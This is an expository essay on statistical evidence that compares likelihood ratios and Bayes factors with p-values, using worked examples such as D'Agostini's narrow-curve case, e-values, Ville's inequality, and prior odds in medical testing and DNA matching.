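Adding a result x to the rejection set raises the false-alarm rate by f0(x) and the power by f1(x), so B10 is the power gained per unit of false-alarm rate. To get the most power, we should therefore add the results with the highest B10 first, until the false-alarm rate reaches α. In the running example B10 is e^(2x−2), which rises with x, so we add the highest readings first. With α = 5%, we reject H0 for readings above 1.645, the cutoff at which B10 is 3.6, and the power is 64%. The two-sided test, which rejects H0 for readings beyond 1.96 in either direction, has the same false-alarm rate but a power of only 52%, because half of its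 false-alarm rate comes from very low readings that almost never occur under H1.

The same result holds if, instead of fixing α, we minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, w1 × α + w2 × β, where β is the chance of missing a true H1. Fowlie (2021) describes this alternative in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors*. Adding x to the rejection set changes the sum by w1 f0(x) − w2 f1(x), so the sum is smallest when we reject exactly those x for which B10 exceeds w1/w2. If each weight is the prior probability of a hypothesis times the loss from wrongly deciding against it, this is the Bayesian rule for minimising expected loss.

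### How often the ratio misleads

The last argument concerns how often a large ratio will support a false H1. It needs neither prior odds nor a choice of α, and it builds on Turing's result that the average Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1. If H0 is true,

average of B10 = Σ f0(x) × f1(x)/f0(x) = Σ f1(x) ≤ 1,

1 ≥ average of B10 ≥ k × P0(B10 ≥ k), so P0(B10 ≥ k) ≤ 1/k.

The first sum can be less than 1 because it covers only the results that are possible under H0. The second line holds because B10 is never negative, so the results with B10 of at least k contribute at least k times their probability to the average. If H0 is true, we will therefore see a ratio of 20 or more at most one time in 20. Swapping the hypotheses in the proof shows that if H1 is true, B10 will be 1/20 or less at most one time in 20.

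Five heads in a row from a fair coin reach the bound exactly, since they occur one time in 32 and give a ratio of 32 in favour of the two-headed coin. The chance of a misleading ratio is usually lower than the bound. For two normal curves of the same width, however far apart, the chance of a misleading ratio of 8 or more is at most 2.1%, compared with a bound of 12.5%.

The bound even holds for someone who calculates the running ratio after every observation and stops as soon as it looks impressive. If H0 is true, the chance that the running ratio ever reaches k, however long the experiment continues, is at most 1/k. This is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an equation for experiments that end after some maximum number of observations. For two point hypotheses we can rearrange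 it as

false-alarm rate = power / average ratio on first reaching k,

with both rates referring to the chance of reaching k in time and the average taken over the false alarms. If the power is 80% and the ratio tends to overshoot a threshold of 20 and land on 25, the false-alarm rate is 3.2% instead of 5%. A researcher who can calculate these terms can use a threshold below 20 and still keep the false-alarm rate at 5%.

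Ordinary p-values lack this protection. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients with a p-value of 0.1, which is promising but not conclusive, so the researchers' boss pays for another 30 patients. Because the researchers would have stopped after some other results, the standard ways of combining the two p-values are invalid, and so is calculating one p-value from all 80 patients. The likelihood ratios for the two batches can still be multiplied, and the 1/k bound applies to the product.

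### One ratio, three ways of using it

For two point hypotheses, Bayesians and frequentists agree on which number to calculate from the data but disagree about how to use it. Neyman and Pearson fix the error rates in advance and report only the decision. In the 5% test above, a reading of 1.7 has a ratio of 4.1 and a reading of 4 has a ratio of about 400, but both lead to rejecting H0. A Bayesian would multiply the prior odds by 4.1 for the first reading and by about 400 for the second. Fowlie similarly says that the Bayesian considers the size of the observed ratio, whereas the frequentist asks how probable a more extreme ratio would be.

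A third group, the *likelihoodists*, read the observed ratio as the Bayesians do but leave out the prior odds. Their main principle is the *law of likelihood*, which the philosopher Ian Hacking gave them in 1965. Under this law, data favour H1 over H0 if they are more probable under H1, and the ratio measures how strongly. A. W. F. Edwards defended a similar view in the book *Likelihood* (1972). Royall, who proposed 8 as a benchmark for fairly strong evidence, separates three questions that people often confuse: what to believe after an observation, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis against another. Royall thinks the likelihood ratio is enough to answer only the question about evidence, and that belief also requires prior odds.

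Hacking soon had doubts. Suppose we capture an enemy tank with serial number 2176 and know that the numbers start at 1. If the enemy made N tanks, and N is at least 2176, this number has probability 1/N, so the best-supported total is 2176. Its likelihood ratio against a total of 3,000 is 1.4. A reading of 1.16 in the running example also has a ratio of 1.4, but Hacking was not inclined to say that the support in two such cases was the same. A Bayesian can answer that the two observations do multiply the odds equally, and that Hacking's unease probably comes from everything else we know about tanks and measurements. A likelihoodist who wants to keep prior opinions out of it can't give this answer.

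### The error-statistical objection

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that a ratio of likelihoods is not evidence by itself. In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), a chapter of a book on severe testing, Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the method would probably have exposed the claim's errors. To judge this, we need to know both the observed result and how often the method would produce such a favourable result if the claim were false. Birnbaum similarly concluded in 1969 that the concept of likelihood offers no way to assess or control the probability of misinterpreting data.

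Mayo discusses an example of Royall's in which a new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients. The success rate is 0.2 under H0 and 0.8 under H1. The likelihood ratio of H1 to H0 is 4⁹/4⁸ = 4, which Royall calls weak evidence for 0.8 over 0.2. A significance test of H0 gives a p-value of about 0.003, which most researchers would call strong evidence against it. Mayo asks whether 4 is small and whether 22 would be a lot. Following Neyman and Pearson, Mayo answers by calculating the probability of a ratio that large under each hypothesis.

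The 1/k bound answers much of this objection when we choose both point hypotheses before seeing the data. It limits the error rate for every ratio, whatever the sample size or the plan for collecting data. For example, if H0 is true, a ratio of 22 or more has a probability of at most 1/22. The proof fails if we invent H1 to fit the data, because f1 then changes with the result and its sum can be far greater than 1. Mayo's most forceful examples use an H1 invented in this way.

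The case of the 17 patients is harder to settle. The exact chance of a ratio of 4 or more under H0 is the p-value, 0.003, so Mayo could say that the bound of 1/4 greatly understates how strongly the data count against a success rate of 0.2. However, the probability of nine or fewer successes is only about 0.01 if the rate is 0.8. The result fits both hypotheses badly, though it fits H1 slightly better. Mayo agrees that it is terrible evidence for a rate as high as 0.8, and thinks the test supports only the vaguer claim that the rate exceeds 0.2. Royall and Mayo seem to be answering different questions, and only Royall's is about the choice between 0.2 and 0.8.

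In a later blog post, *Souvenir From the NISS Stat Debate for Users of Bayes Factors*, Mayo advises anyone who plans to use a Bayes factor to work out how often it would fail to provide evidence against H0 when a rival of interest is true. This is good advice, and easy to follow for two point hypotheses. In the running example, the Bayes factor would fail to do so 16% of the time.

### Why a p-value from H0 alone cannot choose

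Suppose that an experiment measures some quantity with a standard error of 0.1, and that the average of the measurements is 0.2. Under H0 the true mean is 0, and under H1 it is 1. The average lies two standard errors above 0, so the one-sided p-value is 0.023, and a researcher who looks only at H0 will probably reject it. But the average is eight standard errors below 1. The ratio is

B10 = exp(−8²/2) / exp(−2²/2) = e^(−30),

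so the data favour H0 by about 10¹³ to 1. Nobody who has to choose between 0 and 1 should choose 1.

We can keep the data and H0 as they are and change only the alternative:

| Mean under H1 | p-value under H0 | B10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.023 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.023 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.023 | 1/400 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 1/10¹³ |

The p-value stays the same throughout, so it cannot show which of the two hypotheses the data favour. No other mean gives a likelihood ratio above the 7.4 in the second row. In general, if a normally distributed result lies u standard errors from H0, the ratio for any other mean is at most e^(u²/2). *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) shows that this limit also holds approximately for counts of successes in large samples.

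Neyman and Pearson's method goes wrong here if we use it mechanically. The most powerful 5% test rejects H0 when the average exceeds 0.164. This puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio, as the lemma requires, but the threshold is about e^(−34). Allowing a 5% false-alarm rate reduces the chance of missing a true H1 to about 3 in 10¹⁷. If we instead minimise the sum of the two error rates, the cut-off moves to 0.5, where the ratio is 1, and both error rates are about 3 in 10 million. The lemma shows that we should rank results by the ratio, but not that 5% is a sensible false-alarm rate.

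A defender of p-values could reply that the true mean may be neither 0 nor 1, and that a p-value of 0.023 is reason to suspect this. Huisman (2022) makes a similar case in *Are P-values and Bayes factors valid measures of evidential strength?* He thinks that evidence against a false H0 should tend to grow with the sample size, and shows that for normal data this is always true of p-values but not always of Bayes factors. His argument doesn't help with a choice between two point hypotheses, because it concerns a point H0 against a composite alternative that allows any other mean.

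### Rougier's theorem

Under a certain condition the p-value does limit how large the Bayes factor can be. The statistician Jonathan Rougier proved that if the ratio f1/f0 never falls as the test statistic rises, then

p ≤ 1/B10, or equivalently B10 ≤ 1/p.

Rougier (2016) proves this in *The p-value of a simple hypothesis is typically much much smaller*, using the same inequality that gives the 1/k bound. If the condition holds, every result at least as extreme as the observed one has a ratio at least as large. The p-value is therefore no greater than the probability, under H0, of a ratio at least that large, and that probability is at most 1 divided by the observed ratio. Rougier (2019) shows in *p-Values, Bayes Factors, and Sufficiency* that the condition always holds for a family of alternatives that David Cox proposed building from H0 and the test statistic.

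The Bayes factor for a p-value of 0.05 is therefore at most 20, and usually much less. When the alternative is a normal curve with a higher mean, the maximum is 3.9. In that case, a Bayes factor above 32, one of Jeffreys's boundaries for strong evidence, requires a p-value below 0.004. Rougier concludes that rejecting hypotheses at 0.05 "seems positively reckless". The theorem gives only a maximum, though, and the Bayes factor can be far below it. The choice between means of 0 and 1 meets the theorem's condition, but B10 is 10⁻¹³ where the maximum is 44.

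The condition can also fail. *Where to find needles in a haystack?* (2019) gives cases in which the ratio rises and then falls, so that a result with a small p-value can even favour H0. For example, the Cauchy curve is a bell shape with such heavy tails that very distant results are fairly common. If its centre is 0 under H0 and 1 under H1, a reading of 1.6 has a one-sided p-value of 0.18 and a ratio of 2.6. A reading of 100 has a p-value of 0.003 but a ratio of only 1.02, because such a distant result is almost equally probable under both hypotheses. A narrow alternative can also produce the opposite failure, a huge B10 with an unremarkable p-value.

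### E-values

Since about 2020 statisticians have turned the 1/k bound into a general theory of testing. An *e-variable* for H0 is any statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 if H0 is true, and its observed value is an *e-value*. The proof of the bound uses only these two properties, so the bound holds for every e-variable. Chugg and colleagues explain the idea as a bet. Someone who believes H0 should be willing to sell, for one dollar, a ticket that pays the e-value in dollars, since they expect it to pay at most a dollar on average. If we turn one dollar into $1,000 by reinvesting our winnings at every observation, either we have been very lucky or H0 is false.

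B10 is an e-variable whenever H0 is a point hypothesis, even if H1 is composite, according to *Rescaled Bayes factors* (2024). If H1 is a point hypothesis and true, B10 is also the best bet, meaning it has the highest average logarithm of any e-variable. We can prove this from Turing's results. Suppose another e-variable E has an average of exactly 1 under H0. The products f0(x) × E(x) then add up to 1, so they define a point hypothesis Q, and E is the likelihood ratio of Q to H0. If H1 is true, the average logarithm of B10 exceeds that of E by the average weight of evidence for H1 against Q, which is never negative, so E can't do better than B10. Ramdas and Wang prove more generally that for every e-variable there is a likelihood ratio that it never exceeds.

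Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen developed much of this theory in *Safe Testing* (2024), largely so that researchers could decide whether to run another study after seeing the first and still have valid error rates. Two papers from 2026 bring it closer to the older arguments. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) shows that if we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the likelihood ratio is the only natural measure of evidence, and the test with the lowest expected loss compares it with a threshold. Other e-variables keep the 1/k bound but may lead to worse tests.

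*Optimal e-variables under constraints* (2026) looks for the best e-variable that can take only two values, which amounts to a bet on the result of a yes-or-no test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test has to put a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The e-variable then equals power/α if the test rejects H0 and (1 − power)/(1 − α) if it doesn't. In the running example with α at 5%, these values are 12.8 and 0.38, which are also the Bayes factors for someone who knows only the test result. Even with the best cut-off, which is close to the 5% one, the test result gives an average of 5.6 decibans of evidence for H1 if H1 is true, while the reading itself gives 8.7.

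Chugg and colleagues also compare the candidates on 21 properties that statisticians of different schools have wanted in a measure of evidence. The likelihood ratio for two point hypotheses has 16 of them and the p-value has 8, although they warn against treating the list as a scorecard. Three of the five that the likelihood ratio lacks concern composite hypotheses. The ratio also needs a second hypothesis, and we can't combine several ratios unless we know how their data depend on one another.

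A likelihood ratio requires a second hypothesis, but H1 doesn't have to be believable. Boris Ryabko and Viktor Monarev tested random number generators by compressing their output with programs such as zip. If the bits are truly random (H0), compression should hardly ever save space. Every bit saved doubles the likelihood ratio against randomness, so ten saved bits multiply it by about 1,000. This ratio compares H0 with a distribution defined by zip's code lengths, which nobody thinks produced the bits. A large ratio is therefore evidence against H0 but not for H1, and multiplying it by prior odds would make little sense.

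## How a large Bayes factor can go with a p-value near one

When H0 and H1 are normal curves of the same width, a reading can favour H1 strongly only if it lies well away from the centre of H0, so a large Bayes factor comes with a small p-value. D'Agostini gives a pair of point hypotheses for which a large Bayes factor comes with a large p-value, to explain how a gravitational-wave candidate could have a significance of only 1.7 sigma and a Bayes factor of about 10¹⁰.

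H0 is again that the reading comes from the standard normal. Under H1 it comes from a normal curve with the same centre, 0, but a standard deviation of 0.001. Write s0 and s1 for the two standard deviations. Dividing the height of H1's curve at x by the height of H0's gives

B10(x) = (s0/s1) × exp[−(x²/2)(1/s1² − 1/s0²)]

With s0 = 1 and s1 = 0.001, the Bayes factor is 1000 × exp(−999,999 x²/2). It is 1,000 at x = 0 and falls very quickly on either side. Setting it equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives x² = 2 ln(1000) / 999,999, or |x| ≈ 0.0037.

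| Distance from 0 | Height of H0 | Height of H1 | B10 | Two-sided p-value under H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 399 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.399 | 242 | 607 | 0.9992 |
| 0.002 | 0.399 | 54 | 135 | 0.998 |
| 0.003 | 0.399 | 4.4 | 11 | 0.998 |
| 0.0037 | 0.399 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.997 |
| 0.005 | 0.399 | 0.0015 | 1/268 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.242 | almost 0 | 10^(−217,000) | 0.32 |
| 1.96 | 0.058 | almost 0 | 10^(−834,000) | 0.05 |

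Every reading that favours H1 has a p-value above 0.997, so someone who looks only into results with small p-values would ignore all the evidence for H1. A reading of 1.96, which is just "significant" at the usual 5% level, is overwhelming evidence for H0.

### Twelve simulated readings

D'Agostini wrote a short program that picks one of the two hypotheses with equal probability and draws a reading from its curve. It prints the reading, the p-value and the Bayes factor, and reveals the true hypothesis only at the end, so that users can guess first. These are the twelve readings of the published run, in order of their distance from 0:

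| Reading | Two-sided p-value | B10 | True hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.00012 | 1.00 | 993 | H1 |
| −0.00022 | 1.00 | 976 | H1 |
| −0.00029 | 1.00 | 957 | H1 |
| 0.00073 | 0.999 | 769 | H1 |
| −0.00079 | 0.999 | 729 | H1 |
| 0.00117 | 0.999 | 507 | H1 |
| −0.00162 | 0.999 | 268 | H1 |
| 0.22295 | 0.82 | 10^(−10,800) | H0 |
| −0.39258 | 0.70 | 10^(−33,500) | H0 |
| −0.62293 | 0.53 | 10^(−84,300) | H0 |
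| −0.82578 | 0.41 | 10^(−148,000) | H0 |
| −1.03815 | 0.30 | 10^(−234,000) | H0 |

(The program printed the last five Bayes factors as 0 but also gave their logarithms, from which we can recover the powers of ten.)

Choosing the hypothesis with the higher likelihood would have been right all twelve times. If H0 is true, the reading lands within 0.0037 of zero, and so favors H1, only 0.3% of the time. If H1 is true, the reading lands further out, and so favors H0, about 0.02% of the time. The chance of getting all twelve right is therefore about 98%. The p-values, read in the usual way, would have pointed in the wrong direction, since the reading with the smallest one, 0.30, is the strongest evidence for H0.

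A single reading can support H0 far more strongly than H1. It can never give more than 30 decibans in favour of H1, and gives 28 on average if H1 is true. If H0 is true, the average is about 2.2 million decibans in favour of H0, because a typical reading from H0's wide curve is hundreds of standard deviations from the centre of H1's narrow one.

### Height and tail area

Suppose that Anna and Ben each forecast when a parcel will arrive. Both say noon, but Anna's forecast has a standard deviation of one hour and Ben's has a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds. The parcel arrives 2.8 seconds before noon. Anna's best guess was almost exactly right, and the p-value under her forecast is 0.999. But Ben's forecast gave that moment about 740 times the probability density that Anna's did, so the Bayes factor is about 740 in his favor. If one of the two forecasts must be right, and we thought them equally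 likely beforehand, we should bet on Ben's. If the parcel had come at 12:13, the p-value under Anna's forecast would have been lower, at 0.83, but we would have had to rule Ben's out.

The p-value depends on how far the reading lies from the centre of H0, while the Bayes factor compares the heights of the two curves at the reading. The area under each curve is 1, so a curve a thousand times narrower must be a thousand times taller. The probability of a reading between −0.003 and 0.003 is only 0.24% under H0 but 99.7% under H1. Under H0, a reading in that range is unremarkable in that it lies near the centre, but it is very improbable that a reading would lie so close to the centre.

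Demortier and Lyons (2014), in *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics*, point to the same difference between heights and tail areas when they compare p-values with likelihood ratios. They also describe the reverse case, where the narrow curve is the hypothesis under test. A reading of 0.003 then has a p-value of 0.0027 under the narrow curve but still favours it over the wide one by 11 to 1. Statisticians call this conflict Lindley's paradox.

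### The quarrel with the first principle

D'Agostini uses the example to argue against the first principle of the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, that p-values can indicate how incompatible the data are with a model. Wasserstein and Lazar explain the principle this way: "The smaller the p-value, the greater the statistical incompatibility of the data with" H0, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation hold. In the two-widths example, a smaller p-value means stronger evidence for H0, even though every assumption holds. D'Agostini concludes that we should ask whether we can think of an alternative to H0 and, more importantly, believe it, rather than whether the assumptions about H0 hold.

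This also explains why p-values often work in practice. When the p-value is small, H0's curve is usually low at the reading, so we can easily imagine another hypothesis whose curve is much higher there. If that hypothesis is also believable, the reading should move us towards it; otherwise the small p-value is irrelevant. In the two-widths example, the only alternative has an even lower curve than H0 in the tails of H0, so a reading there favours H0.

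The statement can be defended by taking "incompatible" to mean "far from what the model would lead us to expect", since a reading of 1.96 is further from the centre of the standard normal than a reading of 0.001, whatever other hypotheses exist. The sixth principle's warning about large p-values also covers readings near zero, where H1 fits much better than H0. But the explanation of the first principle adds that, if the assumptions hold, a small p-value can count as evidence against H0. That is false as a claim about H0 against this H1, so D'Agostini is right to object to it. His own conclusion holds only if H0 and H1 are the only candidates. A reading of 5 would favour H0 over H1 by an enormous factor, but most people would still start looking for a third hypothesis.

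### The frequentist reply

Frequentists can reply that D'Agostini picked the wrong test statistic. Distance from 0 is a good one when the alternative is broader than H0. For example, if H1 were a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2, the Bayes factor would rise with distance, so distant readings would be the right ones to treat as extreme. Here it falls with distance. The usual two-sided 5% test rejects H0 for readings beyond 1.96, which are more than 1,960 standard deviations from the centre of H1. Its power is about 10^(−834,000), so it is far more likely to reject H0 when H0 is true than when H0 is false.

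By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test ranks results by B10, so the result closest to 0 is the most extreme. Demortier and Lyons note that when there are two hypotheses, physicists conventionally take the tail in the direction of the other hypothesis, which here is towards 0. The p-value of the reading −0.00079 is then the probability, under H0, of a reading within 0.00079 of 0. This is 0.0006, exactly 1 minus the old p-value. A 5% test based on this ranking rejects H0 when the reading is within 0.063 of 0. If H1 is true, the test fails to reject H0 about once in 10^856 times.

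Stark (2016), in a comment on the Association's statement, criticises its definition of a p-value for relying on "extreme" values of a statistical summary, and thinks it should have used nested rejection regions instead. Under that definition, for each false-alarm rate we choose a set of results that would lead us to reject H0, with the sets for lower rates inside the sets for higher ones. The p-value is the lowest rate at which we would reject H0 given the observed result. The sets need not lie in the tails, so here they can be strips around zero.

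D'Agostini anticipates part of this reply in a footnote, inviting anyone who dislikes the two-sided p-value to recalculate it and adding that the substance of the conclusions will not change. This is true if we change from two tails to one, which gives all seven readings from H1 a p-value of about 0.5, but not if we change to the strip around zero. D'Agostini also objects that if a small area under the curve were all that mattered, we could put the rejection region anywhere, which would be absurd. This is a strong objection to tests that specify only H0, because the tails beyond 1.96 and the strip within 0.063 of zero both contain 5% of the standard normal. Neyman and Pearson answer that we use H1 to choose between them.

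In the 2004 paper, D'Agostini complains that scientists' choice among hundreds of tests is basically arbitrary, and that some people look for a test that gives the result they want. The likelihood ratio is always sufficient for testing two point hypotheses, although he says he knows of no sufficient test variable. In the two-widths example, the distance from 0 is sufficient too, because B10 depends on the reading only through its square. The p-value of 0.999 therefore loses no information. Someone who knows H1 and has the p-value to enough decimal places can calculate the Bayes factor from it, provided they take a higher p-value as more evidence for H1.

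### What remains of the criticism

The example shows that a p-value calculated without considering H1 can fail completely, and that a researcher needs to know H1 to avoid this. It does not show that p-values must fail when H1 is narrow. Rougier writes more generally that if the test statistic is not sufficient to assess departures from H0, it would be "foolish" to assess H0 from the p-value alone. In the two-widths example even a sufficient statistic is not enough, because we also need to know which of its values count as extreme. Once we know H1 well enough to decide this, we can also calculate the likelihood ratio, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the p-value.

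The improved p-value still doesn't measure how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over the other. A reading of 0.05 has an improved p-value of 0.04, so the 5% test rejects H0, but this reading is 50 standard deviations from the centre of H1 and favours H0 by about 10^540 to 1. Physicists would catch this mistake because, as Demortier and Lyons explain, they often test H0 and H1 separately and allow for rejecting both. A reading of 0.0000001 has an improved p-value of 0.00000008, which passes the physicists' "five sigma" standard for a discovery (a p-value of about 0.0000003), but its Bayes factor is only 1,000. Both curves are practically flat this close to zero, so a reading of 0.0000001 is no better evidence for H1 than a reading of 0.0001.

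The choice of cut-off also matters:

| Reject H0 if the reading is | False-alarm rate | Power against H1 |
|---|---|---|
| more than 1.96 from zero | 5% | practically 0 |
| within 0.063 of zero | 5% | practically 100% |
| within 0.0037 of zero (B10 above 1) | 0.30% | 99.98% |
| within 0.00125 of zero | 0.10% | 79% |
| within 0.00000036 of zero (five sigma) | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

The third rule, which picks the hypothesis with the higher likelihood, has the lowest sum of error rates. Compared with the second, it reduces the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.3% and loses almost no power. When the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1,000, the power cannot exceed 1,000 times the false-alarm rate, so the five-sigma rule would almost always miss a true H1.

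Another defence accepts the original p-value of 0.999 but claims less for it. Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, distinguishes between p-values that describe how far the data diverge from a model and p-values that come from a rule for deciding between hypotheses. On this view, 0.999 is the first kind and correctly indicates that a reading of −0.00079 does not conflict with the standard normal, while the improved value of 0.0006 is the second kind. Greenland warns that compatibility is much weaker than support, because many other models will fit the data just as well. For example, a randomised trial that finds no difference between the treated and untreated groups is perfectly compatible with a treatment that does nothing, and also with somebody having altered the data to hide an effect.

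Greenland thinks divergence p-values are the right way to summarise the evidence against a model. This is reasonable when no alternative is available, but he agrees with the likelihoodists that measuring support requires specifying the alternatives. So he and D'Agostini disagree about whether a p-value counts as evidence, but they agree that a p-value of 0.999 could not justify choosing H0 over H1.

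Researchers may not often face an alternative like this one. Aust and colleagues looked at 704 published t-tests, which check whether an average differs from some value or from another average. The logarithm of the one-sided p-value rose almost linearly with the logarithm of a standard Bayes factor, although the relationship shifted with the sample size. In a t-test the alternative is that the centre has moved, so distant results favour it. The same study found no clear relationship in 39 published comparisons of two proportions. D'Agostini warns that the two-widths example does not carry over directly to the chi-squared tests that physicists use to check how well a curve fits their data, because the alternative there usually has more adjustable parameters than H0 and is therefore more flexible, not narrower. He calls the example "academic", and it mainly matters when the alternative makes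 a very precise prediction.

### What limits the size of the Bayes factor

At the centre the Bayes factor equals s0/s1, the ratio of the widths. Making H1's distribution ten times narrower makes the Bayes factor there ten times larger. Mathematically it has no upper limit, but in practice the measurement limits it.

Suppose that the instrument adds a normally distributed error of its own. The squares of the standard deviations add, so with an instrument error of 0.01 the readings have a standard deviation of √(0.001² + 0.01²) = 0.01005 under H1 and 1.00005 under H0. The peak drops from 1,000 to about 100:

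| Instrument error | Width of readings under H1 | Width of readings under H0 | Highest possible B10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 1 | 707 |
| 0.01 | 0.01005 | 1.00005 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.4 |

With an error as large as the width of H0, the two hypotheses predict nearly the same readings, and no single measurement can tell them apart. If we can measure the same quantity repeatedly, averaging the readings reduces the error. The average of 100 measurements with an error of 0.01 each has an error of 0.001, which brings the peak Bayes factor back up to 707. The conflict with the p-value weakens as the error grows. When the error is 0.01, readings within 0.030 of zero favour H1, and their p-values are at least 0.976 instead of 0.997.

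Rounding also limits the Bayes factor. If the instrument records only two decimals, the result that most favors H1 is "0.00", which covers readings from −0.005 to 0.005. This result is practically certain under H1 and has probability 0.004 under H0, so B10 is 251. With one decimal, B10 is 25. In general, B10 can't exceed 1 divided by the probability of the recorded result under H0, because the result's probability under H1 is at most 1. A Bayes factor of 10¹⁰ therefore requires a record detailed enough that its probability under H0 is at most one in 10¹⁰.

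This limit applies to each record, not to a whole experiment. Two independent readings of exactly 0, each with a p-value of 1, together give a Bayes factor of a million.

### A narrow curve at 1.7

D'Agostini suggests a second setting for the program to imitate the gravitational-wave candidate. H0 is still the standard normal, but H1 now has its centre at 1.7 and a standard deviation of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. A reading of 1.7 has a two-sided p-value of 0.09. The Bayes factor is

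B10 = (1 / (4 × 10⁻¹⁰)) × e^(1.7²/2) = 2.5 billion × 4.2, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁰.

The reading's distance from the centre of H0 contributes only a factor of 4.2 to the Bayes factor, and the narrowness of H1 contributes a factor of 2.5 billion. The p-value depends only on the distance. If we moved H1 and the reading back to 0, the p-value would rise to 1 and the Bayes factor would still be 2.5 billion. If we moved them out to 3, the p-value would fall to 0.0027 and the Bayes factor would rise to about 2 × 10¹¹. For any p-value, we can therefore find a narrow H1 that gives an enormous Bayes factor.

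Several published limits on the Bayes factor are correct for the alternatives they cover, but those don't include a curve with a width of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a long series of coin tosses with a two-sided p-value of 0.05, *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* gives a limit of about 6.8. Aust and colleagues quote a formula by Sellke and others that gives a limit of 2.46 for the same p-value and 1.7 for a p-value of 0.09. A coin with a slightly different bias scatters its results about as widely as a fair one, and the formula assumes that small p-values become more common when H1 is true. Neither condition holds for such a narrow curve.

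Frequentists can again improve the p-value by changing the test statistic, this time to the distance from 1.7. A reading one H1 standard deviation away from 1.7 then has a p-value of about 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or 6.4 sigma, compared with 1.7 sigma under the usual statistic.

D'Agostini also tells users to print the readings to eleven decimals instead of five, since otherwise every reading from H1 would appear as 1.70000. In a real experiment, a reading known only to five decimals would cover an interval to which H0 gives a probability of about one in a million, so the Bayes factor could not be much higher than a million.

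This assumes that somebody specified H1 before seeing the reading. Anyone can draw a curve around a reading of 1.7 afterwards and make it as narrow as the instrument allows, and the 1/k bound on misleading ratios does not hold for a hypothesis chosen that way. If a theory had predicted 1.7 to nine decimals before the measurement, the factor of 10¹⁰ would be valid evidence for it.

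## What prior odds do, and where they come from

How strongly we should believe a theory depends on the odds we gave it beforehand, even if it has predicted a reading to nine decimals. The table multiplies a range of prior odds by 1,000 and 10¹⁰, the two largest Bayes factors from the examples with narrow curves. The percentages are the resulting probabilities of H1, assuming that either H0 or H1 is true.

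| Prior odds on H1 | Posterior odds if B10 = 1,000 | Posterior odds if B10 = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 (99.9%) | 10¹⁰ to 1 (99.99999999%) |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1 (50%) | 10⁷ to 1 (99.99999%) |
| 1 to 10⁶ | 1 to 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 to 1 (99.99%) |
| 1 to 10⁹ | 1 to 10⁶ (0.0001%) | 10 to 1 (91%) |
| 1 to 10¹² | 1 to 10⁹ (0.0000001%) | 1 to 100 (1%) |

A Bayes factor of 1,000 in favor of H1 makes it nearly certain for someone who started with even odds, but leaves it very improbable for someone who started at a million to one against. A factor of ten billion is enough to make almost any hypothesis probable, but not one that started at a trillion to one against. Such prior odds are less unusual than they sound, since any particular guess at a random twelve-digit number starts there.

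The same Bayes factor multiplies everyone's prior odds, but strong evidence can still end a disagreement in practice. In the right-hand column, people who started at even odds and at 1 to 1,000 both end up with probabilities above 99.9999%, and very few decisions depend on the difference.

### Where prior odds come from

The most solid source of prior odds is a base rate, which is how often H1 is true in similar cases. D'Agostini gives the example of an HIV test that detects every infection but also wrongly flags 0.2% of healthy people. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 1/0.002 = 500 in favour of infection. If about one Italian in 600 is infected, the prior odds for a randomly chosen Italian are about 1/600. A positive result raises them to 500/600, or 0.83, which is a probability of 45%. Many people would call this person almost certainly infected, but they are implicitly assuming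 even prior odds, which would give a probability of 99.8%.

A base rate depends on the group we choose. The figure of one in 600 is right for a randomly chosen Italian but not for someone whose partner is infected. If one in ten such people were infected, the same positive result would give odds of about 56 to 1 in favor of infection.

We can also get prior odds by counting the rival hypotheses. Suppose a suspect's DNA matches a trace from a crime scene, and one unrelated person in a million would match by chance. The match is certain if the suspect left the trace, so the Bayes factor is a million. But if there is no other evidence, and five million other people could equally well have left the trace, the prior odds are 1 to 5,000,000 and the posterior odds are 1 to 5. The probability that the suspect left it is only 17%, because we should expect about five of the five million others to match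 too.

Prakken (2021), in *Recognising and Avoiding Fallacies in Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, notes that people involved in court cases often find such evidence very hard to interpret. One common mistake, the *prosecutor's fallacy*, is to take "one in a million" as the probability that the suspect is innocent, which resembles reading a p-value as the probability of H0. It is also a mistake to dismiss the match as worthless because five other people probably match. The match raised the odds a millionfold, and independent evidence with a Bayes factor of only 100 would raise them to 20 to 1.

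Suppose the police found the suspect by searching a database of 100,000 people, and he was the only match. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) points out that the search doesn't change the likelihood ratio, which is still a million for this suspect. In the Bayesian calculation, the search counts slightly against him because it clears the other 99,999 people in the database. This leaves 4.9 million alternative sources, so the posterior odds rise from 1:5 to 1:4.9. A frequentist would say that one in a million greatly overstates the evidence, because such a search has nearly a 10% chance of producing a match even if the culprit isn't in the database. The Bayesian needs no extra correction for the search because the prior odds already allow for all the other people who might have left the trace.

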